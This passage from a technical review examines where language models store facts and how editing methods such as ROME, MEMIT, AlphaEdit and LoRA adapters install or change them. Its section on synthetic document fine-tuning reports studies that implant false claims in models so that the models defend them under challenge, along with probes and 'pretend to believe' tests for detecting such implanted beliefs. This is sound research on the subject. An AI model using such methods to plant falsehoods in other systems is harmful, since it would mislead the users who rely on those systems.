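The number λ sets how strongly MEMIT protects existing associations. For GPT-J it is 15,000, so MEMIT updates the layer as if it already held 15,000 ordinary associations to preserve. ROME requires the new output to be exact, while MEMIT allows small errors on new facts to limit errors on old ones. With only a few edits, ROME's stricter rule generalizes better to new wordings.

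After 10,000 CounterFact edits to GPT-J, the results were:

| Method | New object preferred | New object preferred on paraphrases | Neighboring subjects correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 15.2% | 17.7% | 83.5% |
| ROME, one edit after another | 50.2% | 50.4% | 50.2% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 99.4% | 77.0% | 46.9% |
| MEMIT | 98.9% | 88.6% | 73.7% |

ROME's scores match random choice between the two objects. The fine-tuned model did well on the first measure but wrote very repetitive text. MEMIT kept the model fluent and installed nearly all of the facts.

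MEMIT did considerably worse when the researchers edited late MLP layers instead, or when they edited attention in either early or late layers. MEMIT is still a common reference point, and *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) uses it to represent methods that locate a fact before editing it.

### ROME and MEMIT compared with a LoRA adapter

Like the plain write, a ROME edit is a rank-1 LoRA adapter on W_down, but its A is (C⁻¹k)ᵀ. The methods differ in how they obtain the two factors.

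| | LoRA adapter | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights changed | Any matrices the experimenter picks | W_down in one layer | W_down in several layers |
| Rank | Chosen in advance | 1 per fact | At most the number of facts, in each layer |
| Input directions | Learned in training | Computed from the subject's key | Computed from all the subjects' keys |
| New output | Learned in training | Found by gradient descent, then written by formula | Found by gradient descent, then written by formula |
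| Protection of other facts | Only through the training data and regularization | Statistics of ordinary text | The same statistics, weighted by λ |

MEMIT's weight updates are low-rank only for small batches of facts. Editing ten facts changes W_down in each edited layer by a matrix of rank at most 10. GPT-J's residual stream has 4,096 dimensions, so the update for a batch of 10,000 facts could be full-rank.

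LoRA training can also use any token in the training text to install a fact, whereas ROME and MEMIT are based on the assumption that the model looks the fact up at the end of the subject's name. An adapter on all three MLP matrices might install the same fact by acting at the last word of the prompt or by changing which hidden units become active. ROME and MEMIT exclude those solutions, so their success can't show which solution ordinary training would find.

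### How attention extracts an attribute

If the MLPs add facts at the subject's name, the model must still select the right one and move it to the end of the prompt. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) studied this step in GPT2-XL and GPT-J in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. For each model, they used about 1,200 prompts that it completed correctly, such as "Beats Music is owned by", where the answer is "Apple".

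The first experiment blocked attention from the last word to other parts of the prompt, a few layers at a time. Blocking attention to the subject in the middle and upper layers reduced the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words in earlier layers reduced it by 35% to 45%. The last word therefore seems to collect the relation from the other words first and the subject afterwards.

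Geva and colleagues next examined what the subject's last token contains by the time attention reads it. They applied the model's output matrix to the residual stream there and took the 50 highest-scoring tokens. For "Iron Man", these included "Marvel", "Stark" and "armor". In the upper layers, nearly half of the 50 tokens were words that appear in connection with the subject in Wikipedia paragraphs, far more than the subject's original embeddings gave. Zeroing the attention or MLP outputs in ten layers at a time showed that the early MLPs supplied most of this information. Geva and colleagues call this process enrichment, and Nief and colleagues use the same word for a similar process in their fine-tuned models.

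So far this agrees with the hypothesis behind ROME, except that the important MLPs are in lower layers. The last step differs, however, because attention heads extracted the answer in about 70% of predictions, and many of those heads had mappings from subjects to attributes in their own weights. The value-output matrices of such a head can turn a vector that represents Beats Music into one that favors "Apple", rather than just copying information already in the vector.

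Such a head may hold part of the fact under the strict definition of storage. The MLPs might add "Apple" to the subject's vector along with many other attributes, and the head might only strengthen it. Alternatively, the head might supply most of "Apple" from its own weights, which is realistic because the value-output matrices can work as an associative memory.

### Early attention in Qwen models

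Tracing newer models has produced a more direct case for attention. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Knowledge Updates*, traced 1,000 prompts in Qwen2.5-7B. The MLPs had strong effects in the middle layers at the subject's last token, as in GPT2-XL. But attention also had a strong effect at the subject's middle and last tokens, peaking within the first five layers and then falling quickly. Liu and colleagues conclude that attention is as critical as the MLPs for storing facts.

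Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, tested 17 models, using 100 facts for each. They found a similar pattern in the GPT and Llama models, where early MLPs mattered most. In Qwen models, and in a DeepSeek model built on Qwen, early attention mattered more, and its effect was concentrated in the fourth layer.

A second test gave a different result. When Choe and colleagues restored the residual stream but put corrupted values back into the early attention layers, the Qwen and DeepSeek models lost very little of the recovery. The same test on early MLPs in the GPT and Llama models caused a large loss. Choe and colleagues think the test failed to suppress attention properly, so they zeroed the attention or MLP outputs at the subject's last token, five layers at a time, and measured how many related words remained in the model's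 predictions. Attention contributed more than the MLPs in the Qwen-based models.

Restoring or zeroing attention cannot show whether attention stores a fact or only reads the subject's name. At "Needle", the model needs attention to get information about the previous word, "Space". Restoring early attention gives the later MLPs a clean version of the full name, and zeroing it leaves them with just "Needle". Both interventions would have large effects even if the attention weights stored no facts about Seattle.

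The same problem arose in earlier tracing work. Attention in the first layers was more important in GPT-J than in GPT2-XL. In the ROME paper, Meng and colleagues suggested that attention might store more facts in GPT-J, or that a model with fewer layers has to gather the subject's name in one or two of them. In the MEMIT paper, they favored the second explanation, because holding GPT-J's attention outputs at their corrupted values did not change the tracing curve. The Qwen result looks much the same, since restoring early attention has a large effect and corrupting it again has almost none.

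A better test would be to zero early attention for single-token names, which the model doesn't have to combine from several tokens. If recall still fell sharply, the case for storage in attention would be much stronger.

### Editing attention and MLPs together

Liu and colleagues also tested their idea by editing with their method, IntAttn-Edit, which applies MEMIT's formula to both W_O and the MLP's output matrix. The key for W_O is its input, the combined output of the heads. In Qwen2.5-7B they edited W_O in layers 2 to 4 and the MLPs in layers 4 to 8.

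They then scaled the two updates by each component's share of the tracing effect. Attention's share was 0.3 in Qwen, so the method applied 30% of the attention update and 70% of the MLP update. In Mistral-7B the shares were 0.1 and 0.9. With 500 edits at once, the success rates were:

| Model and dataset | MEMIT | Attention and MLPs |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, ZsRE | 91.06% | 92.10% |
| Mistral-7B, ZsRE | 83.58% | 86.15% |
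| Mistral-7B, WikiData counterfacts | 72.16% | 77.81% |

The joint method did better each time, but the gain on Qwen was about five facts out of 500. With 300 ZsRE edits on Qwen, AlphaEdit, which changes only MLPs, succeeded more often than the joint method (94.98% against 93.96%).

With 300 and 500 ZsRE edits, the gains were larger in Mistral than in Qwen, although Qwen had less room to improve. If the gains came from updating facts stored in attention, we might expect them to be largest in Qwen, where attention's share was three times its share in Mistral. The method adds an attention update to MEMIT and shrinks the MLP update. The smaller MLP update could explain part of the improvement, especially on unrelated facts.

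Tamayo, Gonzalez-Agirre and colleagues (2025), in *Mass-Editing Memory with Attention in Transformers*, instead combined MEMIT with corrections to attention heads. They used MEMIT to install 1,000 facts in Águila-7B, which they tested in English and Catalan. They then trained a small classifier on each attention head's output to tell the new facts from the old ones, and picked the 16 heads where this worked best. For each of those heads, they learned one correction vector, which the model adds to the head's output.

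For edits made in Catalan, the corrections raised success rates by at most about 3 points, but the gap in probability between the new and old objects grew more. On Catalan paraphrases, this gap rose from 40.4 points with MEMIT alone to between 46 and 51 points with the corrections.

Each head adds the same correction vector whatever the prompt is about. The vector can't distinguish one subject from another, so these corrections can't be where the facts are stored. Tamayo and colleagues also found that corrections learned on one set of facts worked about as well, and sometimes better, when they installed a different set. The corrections seem to help the model express whatever MEMIT has written, so they are evidence about how facts are read out.

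### Edits that later attention undoes

A model can also still give the old answer after an edit to an MLP. In *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025) describe a model edited to name Donald Trump instead of Joe Biden as president of the United States. The model completes "The President of the United States is" with the new name, but it goes back to Biden if the prompt first asks "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?" They call this superficial editing.

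They tested three kinds of prefix: a Wikipedia summary of the old answer, repetitions of the old answer, and a question like the one about Biden. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with CounterFact edits, the edited models reverted at these rates:

| Method | Wikipedia summary | Repetition | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 54.95% | 61.74% | 38.37% |
| MEMIT | 52.75% | 40.15% | 37.21% |
| AlphaEdit | 72.53% | 68.18% | 34.52% |

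All three methods had a 100% success rate on the ordinary prompts. But Xie and colleagues built the test set from cases where they had already seen the problem, so these rates don't measure how often edits fail in general.

To find the cause, they copied activations from a run with the prefix into a run without it. The prefix had its effect in two places. At the subject's last token, it weakened the new answer in the early layers (roughly 5 to 15), but the new answer still ranked above the old one there. At the end of the prompt, attention heads in the later layers added the old answer back.

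Zeroing those heads helped only partly. In the Llama model edited with ROME, the average probability of the old answer fell from 57.2% to 35.6%, but that of the new answer rose only from 16.5% to 20.7%. The new answer improved most in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct edited with MEMIT, where its probability rose from 12.2% to 26.1% and the old answer's fell from 57.5% to 32.4%.

Xie and colleagues then broke each head's part of W_O into separate output directions. In the head with the clearest result, the most important 5% of directions were enough to put the old answer among the five highest-scoring tokens in 64% of cases, while the new answer appeared there in less than 5% of cases. They conclude that these heads contain the original knowledge.

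This would fit the subject-to-attribute mappings that Geva and colleagues found in attention heads, since ROME and MEMIT leave those weights unchanged. But the model could also get the old answer from the prefixes, because the question and the repetitions contain it word for word, and a Wikipedia summary normally does too. A head that copies names from the prompt would also produce "Biden", and its output directions would decode to "Biden", without storing anything about who is president. Replacing Biden in the prefix with someone who was never president would help distinguish copying from a stored mapping, because a copying head should then push the model toward that person's name.

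## Whether installed facts are used in reasoning

Most of the tests so far check whether a model can repeat an installed fact, sometimes in new words, which is weak evidence that it knows the fact. A model can learn to answer "Rome" when asked where the Eiffel Tower is and still plan a trip to Paris to see it. Facts learned in pretraining affect answers to questions that never mention them, so a stronger test checks whether installed facts do too.

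### Training on documents that take a claim for granted

Synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF) trains a model on many generated documents that presuppose a claim. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, used it to install 24 claims, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. For each claim, they started with several paragraphs describing a world in which it is true, including background and likely consequences. A language model then listed kinds of document (news articles, textbooks, academic papers), proposed specific documents of each kind, and wrote and revised them.

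Slocum and colleagues mixed 40,000 synthetic documents of about 500 tokens each with 40,000 ordinary web pages, and trained a rank-64 LoRA adapter to predict the text, as in pretraining. They put a marker at the start of each synthetic document. Without the marker and the web pages, the model tended to bring up the claim in answers to unrelated questions. Using both made this less common but did not eliminate it.

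The claims varied in plausibility:

| Kind of claim | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Egregious | 9 | Gravity follows an inverse cube law |
| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane |
| Events before the model's knowledge cutoff | 5 | Dustin Johnson turned down LIV Golf in 2022 |
| Events after the cutoff | 5 | The US dropped its April 2025 tariff plan within days |

Slocum and colleagues compared SDF with a system prompt and with AlphaEdit, which edits MLP weights directly. The prompt was the best of 20 that Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote to be as convincing as possible.

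### How AlphaEdit protects other facts

AlphaEdit builds on MEMIT but allows only changes that leave a sample of old keys alone. It collects keys from ordinary text and finds the directions that those keys hardly use. Let P be the matrix that projects a vector onto these unused directions. For a single edit with key k and desired output v, the update is

ΔW = (v − Wk) kᵀP / (kᵀPk + λ)

where λ limits the size of the change. Every protected key becomes zero when multiplied by P, so the update adds nothing to its output.

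In the earlier example, the Eiffel Tower's key was (1, 0) and the Louvre's was (0.6, 0.8). To protect the Louvre's key, P removes the part of the tower's key that lies along it, leaving (0.64, −0.48). With λ = 0, dividing by 0.64 gives (1, −0.75), the same row that changed the tower's location to Rome without affecting the Louvre.

AlphaEdit scores high on recall tests. Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, made 2,000 CounterFact edits to Llama3-8B. The edited model ranked the new object above the old one in 99.25% of cases on the original prompts and 93.40% on paraphrases. Its score on neighboring subjects fell from 89.48% to 68.96%, so protecting a sample of keys does not protect every related fact. Performance held steady through 3,000 edits and declined after about 5,000.

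### Use in other tasks

Slocum and colleagues tested whether models used the claims when answering three kinds of question. For the false claim that bakers should bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F, they asked the model to write code for a smart oven, where the temperature matters but isn't the subject. They also asked about safety rules in commercial kitchens, which would depend on the baking temperature, and for a rough estimate of a bakery's equipment budget, which depends on how quickly hot ovens wear out. Another language model judged whether each answer fitted the false claim or the truth, and the researchers left out ambiguous answers.

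SDF and prompting both passed, except on practical tasks involving egregious claims, where neither worked well. AlphaEdit largely failed. In one example, the researchers installed the claim that traders unconsciously favor prices at Fibonacci ratios, then asked whether a finance degree should require psychology courses. The SDF model recommended the courses and cited the invented research behind the claim. The AlphaEdit model gave a balanced answer that never mentioned the claim.

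Some of SDF's success may come from making the claim too prominent. A model that brings up Fibonacci ratios more often than it should will also bring them up when they are relevant.

### Resistance to challenge

The next tests challenged the claim. In one, the prompt included a warning that the model had just been trained on something false and an instruction to "answer according to what you actually believe, not what you were taught". In another, the model had to find the errors in a text that assumed the claim was true. In a third, Claude 4 Sonnet argued against the claim for four turns.

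Prompted models often gave up the claim, and AlphaEdit models also did badly. SDF models mostly kept it, and the exceptions were mainly egregious claims. Some SDF models defended the claim with details from their training documents. The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticize a text that stated it.

Longer reasoning made little difference. Slocum and colleagues installed six claims in Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, and had it reason for up to about 1,200 tokens. It switched between the false claim and the truth in at most 10% of its answers. The researchers note that current training may not teach models to question what they have learned.

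A model might also only be pretending to believe an installed fact. To check this, the researchers told an unmodified model to pretend that a claim was true. It did well on ordinary questions. When they also told it to examine its own reasoning, it did badly, but the SDF models did not.

### Internal representation

Slocum and colleagues also trained a linear probe on activations to separate true from false statements about ordinary subjects, then applied it to the installed claims. With both SDF and prompting, the probe usually classified the false claim as true and the original fact as false, though less often for egregious claims.

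Prompted models pass this test and then drop the claim under pressure, so passing it isn't enough to show lasting knowledge. When the researchers told the models to examine their beliefs, the probe's reading fell more for prompted models than for SDF ones.

In a stricter test, the researchers looked for any direction in the activations that separates installed falsehoods from truths. They installed 20 false and 20 true claims in Llama 3.1 8B and also used 20 facts they had not installed. They tested each of these 60 topics with a probe trained on the other 59. The probes identified most of the false claims, but missed all those about events after the cutoff and three of the five about events before it.

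Both results are hard to interpret. Many of the post-cutoff claims were already plausible to the original model, because the researchers had made them by reversing surprising real events. A probe that flags a claim as false may also be detecting something other than falsehood. The synthetic documents used words such as "unexpected" far more often than ordinary web pages do, and the probe seems to have responded partly to how normal a statement sounded.

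### Why this doesn't show that local edits are shallow

SDF and AlphaEdit differ in much more than where they write, so comparing them doesn't show that facts written into a few MLP weights stay shallow while facts spread through the network become part of what the model knows. SDF trained the model on about 20 million tokens of varied text for each claim, whereas AlphaEdit used a list of short sentences, each changing one object to another.

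AlphaEdit's sentence format suits some claims badly. Slocum and colleagues had to break each story into separate edits, such as one giving the margin by which a Kansas abortion amendment passed. The model can't connect that sentence to the other edits if it leaves out Kansas and the year, but including them means that the key AlphaEdit computes at the end of the subject also contains information about the surrounding words. Giving AlphaEdit more rewordings of each claim brought no consistent improvement, so the number of sentences alone doesn't explain its failure.

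Variety in the data has a large effect even when the training method stays the same. The researchers compared 40,000 paraphrases of one description with 40,000 documents from many different prompts. Both worked about equally well on direct questions, but the varied documents did much better on indirect ones, a difference that a recall test would not have shown.

The size of the weight change matters less. A rank-1 adapter did much worse than a rank-64 adapter after one pass through the documents, but after ten passes it also implanted the claims strongly. With enough training, a very small update can therefore install a fact that the model uses and keeps asserting when challenged.

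The framing of the training text also matters. Labeling the documents as false weakened only the egregious claims. But when the researchers trained the model on chats whose system prompt told it to pretend the claim was true, it did not assert the claim without that prompt. The adapter may still have held the information, tied to the instruction to pretend.

A later method, from *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026), puts the claim in the system prompt during training too, using 200 to 500 documents per claim. This worked better than prompting an unmodified model, but the resulting belief gave way more easily under repeated challenge than one from ordinary SDF. The ordinary SDF models were trained on 10,000 documents per claim, so the amount of data differs here as well.

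An experimenter could test the effect of location alone by training an adapter on the full set of SDF documents but placing it only in the MLP layers that AlphaEdit edits. If the model then used the claim in other tasks and defended it, the narrow placement could not explain why AlphaEdit's edits were shallow.

### Why two installed facts may not combine

Combining two facts is a simpler test of reasoning than estimating a bakery's budget. Suppose one adapter installs "Narik's spouse is Frosk" and another installs "Frosk lives in Zint". The test is whether the model, with both adapters on, outputs "Zint" when asked where Narik's spouse lives.

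Chen and colleagues prove that adding the adapters won't work in their one-layer model, where each adapter is a rank-one write. The spouse adapter responds to a key made from "Narik" and "spouse", and the home adapter to a key made from "Frosk" and "home". The two-step question contains "Narik", "spouse" and "home", so its key partly overlaps with both. The adapters change the scores by

c₁(Frosk − Narik's old spouse) + c₂(Zint − Frosk's old home)

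where c₁ and c₂ measure the overlaps. If all the word vectors have the same length and point in unrelated directions, the formula in the proof gives c₁ ≈ 0.41 and c₂ ≈ 0.57. Frosk gains 0.41 and Zint gains 0.57. If the original model gave a score of 1 to the home of Narik's old spouse, that answer still wins.

Doubling the home adapter would raise Zint to about 1.15 and produce the right answer. But Frosk's name isn't in the question, so the adapter is responding only to the word "home". It would push the model toward Zint just as strongly if the question were about anyone else's spouse.

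The model never computes "Frosk" as an intermediate result that it could use to look up the next fact. A deeper model could produce "Frosk" in one layer and look up the home in a later one. But the home fact would have to be available in that later layer, and training on each fact separately does nothing to encourage this.

### Two-step questions in real models

Chen and colleagues tested the prediction on six models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. They made 100 chains, each linking a person to a spouse and the spouse to a home, and trained MLP adapters on many wordings of each single step. They combined the adapters by averaging them or by using Arrow, which gives more weight to adapters whose main input direction matches the current activations.

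With one adapter per step, accuracy on two-step questions never exceeded 8.8%. Asking the models to reason step by step didn't solve the problem. An adapter trained directly on the two-step answers scored 100%, so the questions were learnable.

The models also failed to combine the facts when a single adapter was trained on both steps, so merging adapters isn't the only obstacle. They scored at most 10.9%, and when the names and places were invented, five of the six models scored 0%.

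The main exception came from adding worked examples. Each adapter still learned only one step for the people in the test, but it also trained on both steps for other, invented people, with answers that wrote out the reasoning. Accuracy rose to between 73.5% and 95.1% when the test used real names and Arrow combined the adapters. Without the written reasoning, the same extra facts gave at most 11.8%. Accuracy was still 43.1% to 92.2% when the examples used different relations, such as where someone's spouse studies.

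Writing out the steps probably helps because it splits one hard question into two easy ones. Once the model has written "Frosk", the name is in its context, and an adapter has already learned to answer the next question. The model had the facts but needed to learn a procedure for using them.

The exception has limits. Averaging the adapters instead of using Arrow scored at most 14.7%, even with the worked examples. Scores on invented names were also much lower, ranging from 5.1% to 64.7% with Arrow. On LLaMA-7B, an older model, a method that learned how to weight the adapters from half of the two-step questions scored only 21% on the other half.

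This also helps explain how SDF models could use a claim in a budget estimate. Their training documents described the claim and its consequences, and the models could write out their reasoning before answering, so they did not have to combine two bare facts in a single step.

### Attention and MLP adapters on two-step questions

Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with adapters on attention, on the MLPs or on both. This tests placement on something beyond recall. With worked examples, real names and Arrow, the accuracies were:

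| Model | Attention | MLP | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 6.9% | 73.5% | 41.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10.8% | 85.3% | 93.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 33.3% | 94.1% | 90.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 14.7% | 89.2% | 90.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 30.4% | 95.1% | 94.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 25.5% | 90.3% | 94.1% |

The MLP adapters do far better than the attention adapters, by a much wider margin than in most recall tests. This does not necessarily show that facts in MLP layers are easier to reason with. The adapters had equal rank rather than equal size, and much of the gap may come from how they were combined.

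On Qwen2.5-14B, an attention adapter trained directly on the two-step answers scored 100% when used alone, the same as the MLP adapter. When Arrow combined it with the two single-step adapters, accuracy fell to 39%, compared with 70% for the MLP version. The attention adapter had learned the answers, so the loss must have come from combining it with the others.

Placement made almost no difference without worked examples. On the same model with invented names, a single adapter trained on both steps scored 0% whether it was on attention, the MLPs or both. A better comparison would train one adapter at each placement on both steps and the worked examples, so that the combining method could not affect the result.

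Slocum and colleagues compared editing methods and adapter ranks but did not compare attention and MLP placements, so their results can't show whether a claim installed through attention would hold up under challenge as well as one installed through the MLPs.

### Harm to what the model already knew

Installing a fact can also damage others, including facts the model would need to reason with the new one. In *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter*, Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025) looked for the point at which this happens in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They trained rank-1 adapters on the MLP matrices with between 1 and 3,000 facts the model did not know.

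They sorted 21,036 questions by whether the model answered them correctly always, sometimes or never across ten prompts. After training, they counted the questions that had moved to a lower or higher category. Without any extra training data, the results were:

| New facts | New facts recalled | Moved down | Moved up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 5.3% | 3.4% |
| 10 | 100% | 24.5% | 2.1% |
| 50 | 100% | 14.8% | 6.0% |
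| 100 | 98% | 17.2% | 6.7% |
| 500 | 100% | 19.5% | 9.6% |
| 3,000 | 98% | 23.5% | 22.2% |

Installing fewer facts does not remove the harm. Ten facts did slightly more damage than 3,000. The gains at 3,000 look better than they are because the questions include the new facts.

Training on a handful of examples for ten passes, at a fairly high learning rate, likely caused the damage by pushing the model toward a few answers. After training on ten facts, the model gave about half as many different answers, and it answered "Alençon" 9,393 times. Of the 2,732 questions it had always answered correctly, it now always got 409 wrong. Lack of space can't explain the damage, because a rank-1 adapter on all the MLP matrices of this model has about 1.8 million parameters, or 177,000 for each of the ten facts.

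Training also made the model guess instead of refusing when it lacked an answer. The original model refused to answer about 15% of the questions, while adapted models trained on ten or more facts almost never refused. Some of the apparent gains in knowledge came from this change, because some of the guesses were right.

Pletenev and colleagues tried to limit the harm by mixing facts the model already knew into the training data. With ten known facts for each of 3,000 new ones, the share of questions that moved down fell from 23.5% to 14.9%, but the model recalled only 48% of the new facts, so part of the protection may have come from learning less. Adding ten paraphrases of each new question instead kept recall at 99%, but 25.3% of the questions moved down. Both kinds of extra data could also lower scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning.

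All of these adapters were on the MLPs, so the study can't show whether attention adapters would do less damage. In the six-block model that Iofinova and Alistarh edited, attention adapters tended to preserve more of the other facts. Repeating the ten-fact experiment with attention adapters on Llama-3.1-8B would test whether that holds in a larger model, and would take little compute.

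## What a successful local change shows about storage

Results from placement experiments invite an argument like this:

1. An adapter at site S installs a fact.
2. A comparable adapter elsewhere does not.
3. So S has something that facts of this kind need and the other sites lack.
4. A model keeps the facts it learned in pretraining wherever new ones are easiest to install.
5. So the model stores facts of this kind at S.

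It is easy to check whether changing site S is enough to install a fact, because the rest of the model stays frozen while the adapter trains. If the adapter works and the fact is an invented phone number, the new digits must be in the change to S. Adapters at other sites often work too, and when they fail, the training run may be the cause. The inference that the model stores facts it already knew in S has the least support.

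### Testing the link fact by fact

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* compared causal tracing with editing using averages over many facts. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* compared them for each fact separately. It located facts with causal tracing, which restores clean activations in a corrupted run, and changed them with ROME, which writes one fact into one MLP matrix. If a fact is easiest to change where it is stored, and tracing finds that place, then edits should work better at layers where that fact has a large tracing effect.

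They took 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J already knew and edited each one at nine different layers, one layer at a time. They scored an edit by how much of the possible improvement it achieved:

(P_after − P_before) / (1 − P_before)

Here P is the probability of the new, false object. An edit that raises it from 2% to 51% scores 0.49 / 0.98 = 0.5. The tracing effect was also a fraction, the share of the lost probability recovered by restoring five neighboring MLP layers.

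At layer 6, which ROME edits by default in GPT-J, the correlation between the size of a fact's tracing effect and the success of the edit was −0.13. At most other layers it was close to zero. Many facts had their largest tracing effects in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, far from the layers that ROME and MEMIT normally edit, yet both methods could still change those facts.

The researchers then used regression to see what predicts the edit score:

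| Predictor | Share of variance explained |
|---|---|
| Choice of layer | 94.7% |
| Tracing effect | 1.6% |
| Both | 94.8% |

These numbers are less damaging than they look. ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so most of the variance probably comes from the difference between the last layer and the others, which leaves very little for a second predictor to explain.

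The follow-up experiments are more convincing because they left more room. The researchers added MEMIT and two kinds of fine-tuning, one on a single layer and one on five, and tried five editing problems. For the prompt "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in", the problems were:

| Problem | Subject in the prompt | Goal of the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Error injection | Clean | Make "Sweden" more likely |
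| Tracing reversal | Clean | Bring back the answer the model gives when noise hides the subject |
| Fact erasure | Clean | Make "Spain" less likely |
| Fact amplification | Clean | Make "Spain" more likely |
| Fact forcing | Noisy | Make "Spain" more likely |

Across these problems and methods, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, and tracing effects added at most 3.2 percentage points.

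Causal tracing came closest to guiding edits successfully in fact forcing, which uses the same noisy input and target as tracing. If tracing can guide any edit, it should guide this one. With fine-tuning, tracing added about 3 points of explained variance, compared with at most about 1.5 in the other experiments. The effect was statistically significant (p < 0.0001), but always editing an early-to-middle layer would still have worked better than using tracing to choose the layer.

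The researchers suggest that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Information builds up in the residual stream from layer to layer, so a strong edit in one layer can override what several others contribute. On this view, the results of causal tracing and editing can disagree without either being wrong, because tracing shows which activations carry a fact while the model runs, and editing shows where a weight change will alter the answer.

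The researchers also point out a difficulty with their own explanation. Reordering a transformer's layers badly damages the model, so later layers must depend on getting the right information at the right time. That makes it odd that a fact can enter the residual stream almost anywhere.

The study covered only MLP layers, in GPT-J and GPT2-XL, so it doesn't directly test whether attention or the MLP is the better place to edit. It is evidence against inferring where a fact is stored from which layer is best to edit.

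### Average locations and individual facts

In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Park and Jo (2026) studied models that generate text by filling in masked words over several steps instead of repeatedly predicting the next word. They measured the tracing effect across layers at the last token of the subject, then tested how well MEMIT worked in each group of four layers. The rank correlation between tracing effect and MEMIT performance was 0.98 in LLaDA and 0.33 in Dream, which seems at first to support tracing, at least in LLaDA.

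In Dream, edits kept working in later layers, where the tracing effect had already fallen. Inaccurate tracing is unlikely to be the reason, because Park and Jo also located facts using gradients and by zeroing MLP outputs, and in Dream the results of each method had a correlation of 0.98 with those from tracing. The three methods agreed on where recall happens, but editing worked over a much wider range of layers.

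The 0.98 correlation doesn't contradict the GPT-J result, because the two studies correlated different things. Park and Jo averaged over facts and tested whether layers with larger tracing effects are better layers to edit. The GPT-J study tested whether, at a given layer, facts with larger tracing effects are easier to edit. Suppose every fact is easiest to edit at layer 6, and the average trace peaks there too. The average curves for tracing and editing could match almost perfectly, even if a fact whose own trace peaks at layer 18 is just as easy to edit at layer 6 as any other. An average trace may therefore be a sensible guide to which layers to try first, but it is much weaker evidence of where a particular fact is stored.

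The location can also change with the wording of the prompt. In Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026), in *KNOWLEDGEDEBUGGER*, a paper that presents an interactive tool for exploring edits, causal tracing on GPT2-XL gave these results for prompts whose answer is "Paris" or "Seattle":

| Prompt | Traced layer |
|---|---|
| The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of | 16 |
| You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of | 12 |
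| The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in | 20 |
| The Space Needle is located in downtown | 18 |
| You can find the Space Needle in downtown | 14 |

The weights were the same for every prompt, so the peak's shift from layer 12 to layer 20 can't mean that a single stored copy of "Eiffel Tower, located in, Paris" moved. Either several layers contribute and the wording changes which one matters most, or the peak is too noisy to identify a single layer. Benz and colleagues call these cases exploratory, and the traces did fall in roughly the same part of the 48-layer model.

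They also give an example in which an installed answer seems to behave differently from the one it replaced. GPT2-XL completes "Elon Musk was born in" with "South Africa". When they applied the output matrix to the residual stream after each layer, a sign of this answer first appeared among the ten highest-scoring tokens at layer 39. After they used ROME at layer 17 to change the birthplace to Germany, "Germany" was already the top token at layer 24.

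If the edit had only replaced the stored birthplace, we would expect the new answer to appear at about the same depth as the old one. This is one example, and ROME optimizes its new output to make the answer very likely, so "Germany" may appear early only because the signal is strong. Still, the difference in depth is a reason to be careful about using installed facts as stand-ins for facts learned in pretraining.

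### The best edit at a random site

An experimenter who finds that an edit works at a suspected site should also try it at other sites. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) did this for truthfulness, the tendency to give true answers to questions that people often get wrong. They used Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads, and the 817 TruthfulQA questions.

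The experiment started from an existing method called Inference-Time Intervention, which trains a small classifier on each attention head's output to tell truthful answers from untruthful ones. The method picks the 16 heads whose classifiers do best and adds a fixed vector to each head's output. This made the answers more truthful. Doing the same at 16 random heads worked much less well (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸) and often had no noticeable effect.

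This is weaker evidence than it appears that the 16 chosen heads are special. The method computes its vectors from the same activations it uses to choose the heads, so the vectors may be poor at heads where the classifier does badly. The random heads might have worked just as well with better vectors.

Wang and Veitch therefore looked for the best edit at each site by training it. They put a rank-1 LoRA adapter on W_O. If o is the combined output of all the heads in a layer, the adapter adds

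(a·o) W_O b

to the residual stream. The trained vector a determines the strength of the edit, and b determines its content. Each head has its own 128 entries in b, so setting the other entries to zero makes the edit act through the chosen heads only. They trained a and b with IPO, an objective that makes truthful answers more likely relative to untruthful ones, up to a limit. As a benchmark for full alignment, they ran the same training with every head available.

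Trained edits at the 16 chosen heads did about as well as full alignment. Edits at 16 random heads often did too, even though the same random heads had looked useless before. Wang and Veitch then tried editing single heads, using 24 picked at random. Five matched full alignment, and none of the five had a high classifier score.

The single-head edits are a little less local than they sound. Wang and Veitch describe a restriction on b but not on a, so the strength of an edit could still depend on all 32 heads in its layer. This doesn't weaken the comparison with random sites, since the same is true of edits to the chosen heads.

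They conclude that a successful edit by itself is little or no evidence that a site encodes the behavior. They accept that "localized" can mean several things, from "an edit here can change the behavior" to "the model cannot do without this site". But they see no useful sense in which a behavior is localized to a site that does no better than a random one.

### Does the result carry over to facts?

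An edit's success at one site can't show that the site is special until someone has tried other sites, whatever the edit is meant to change.

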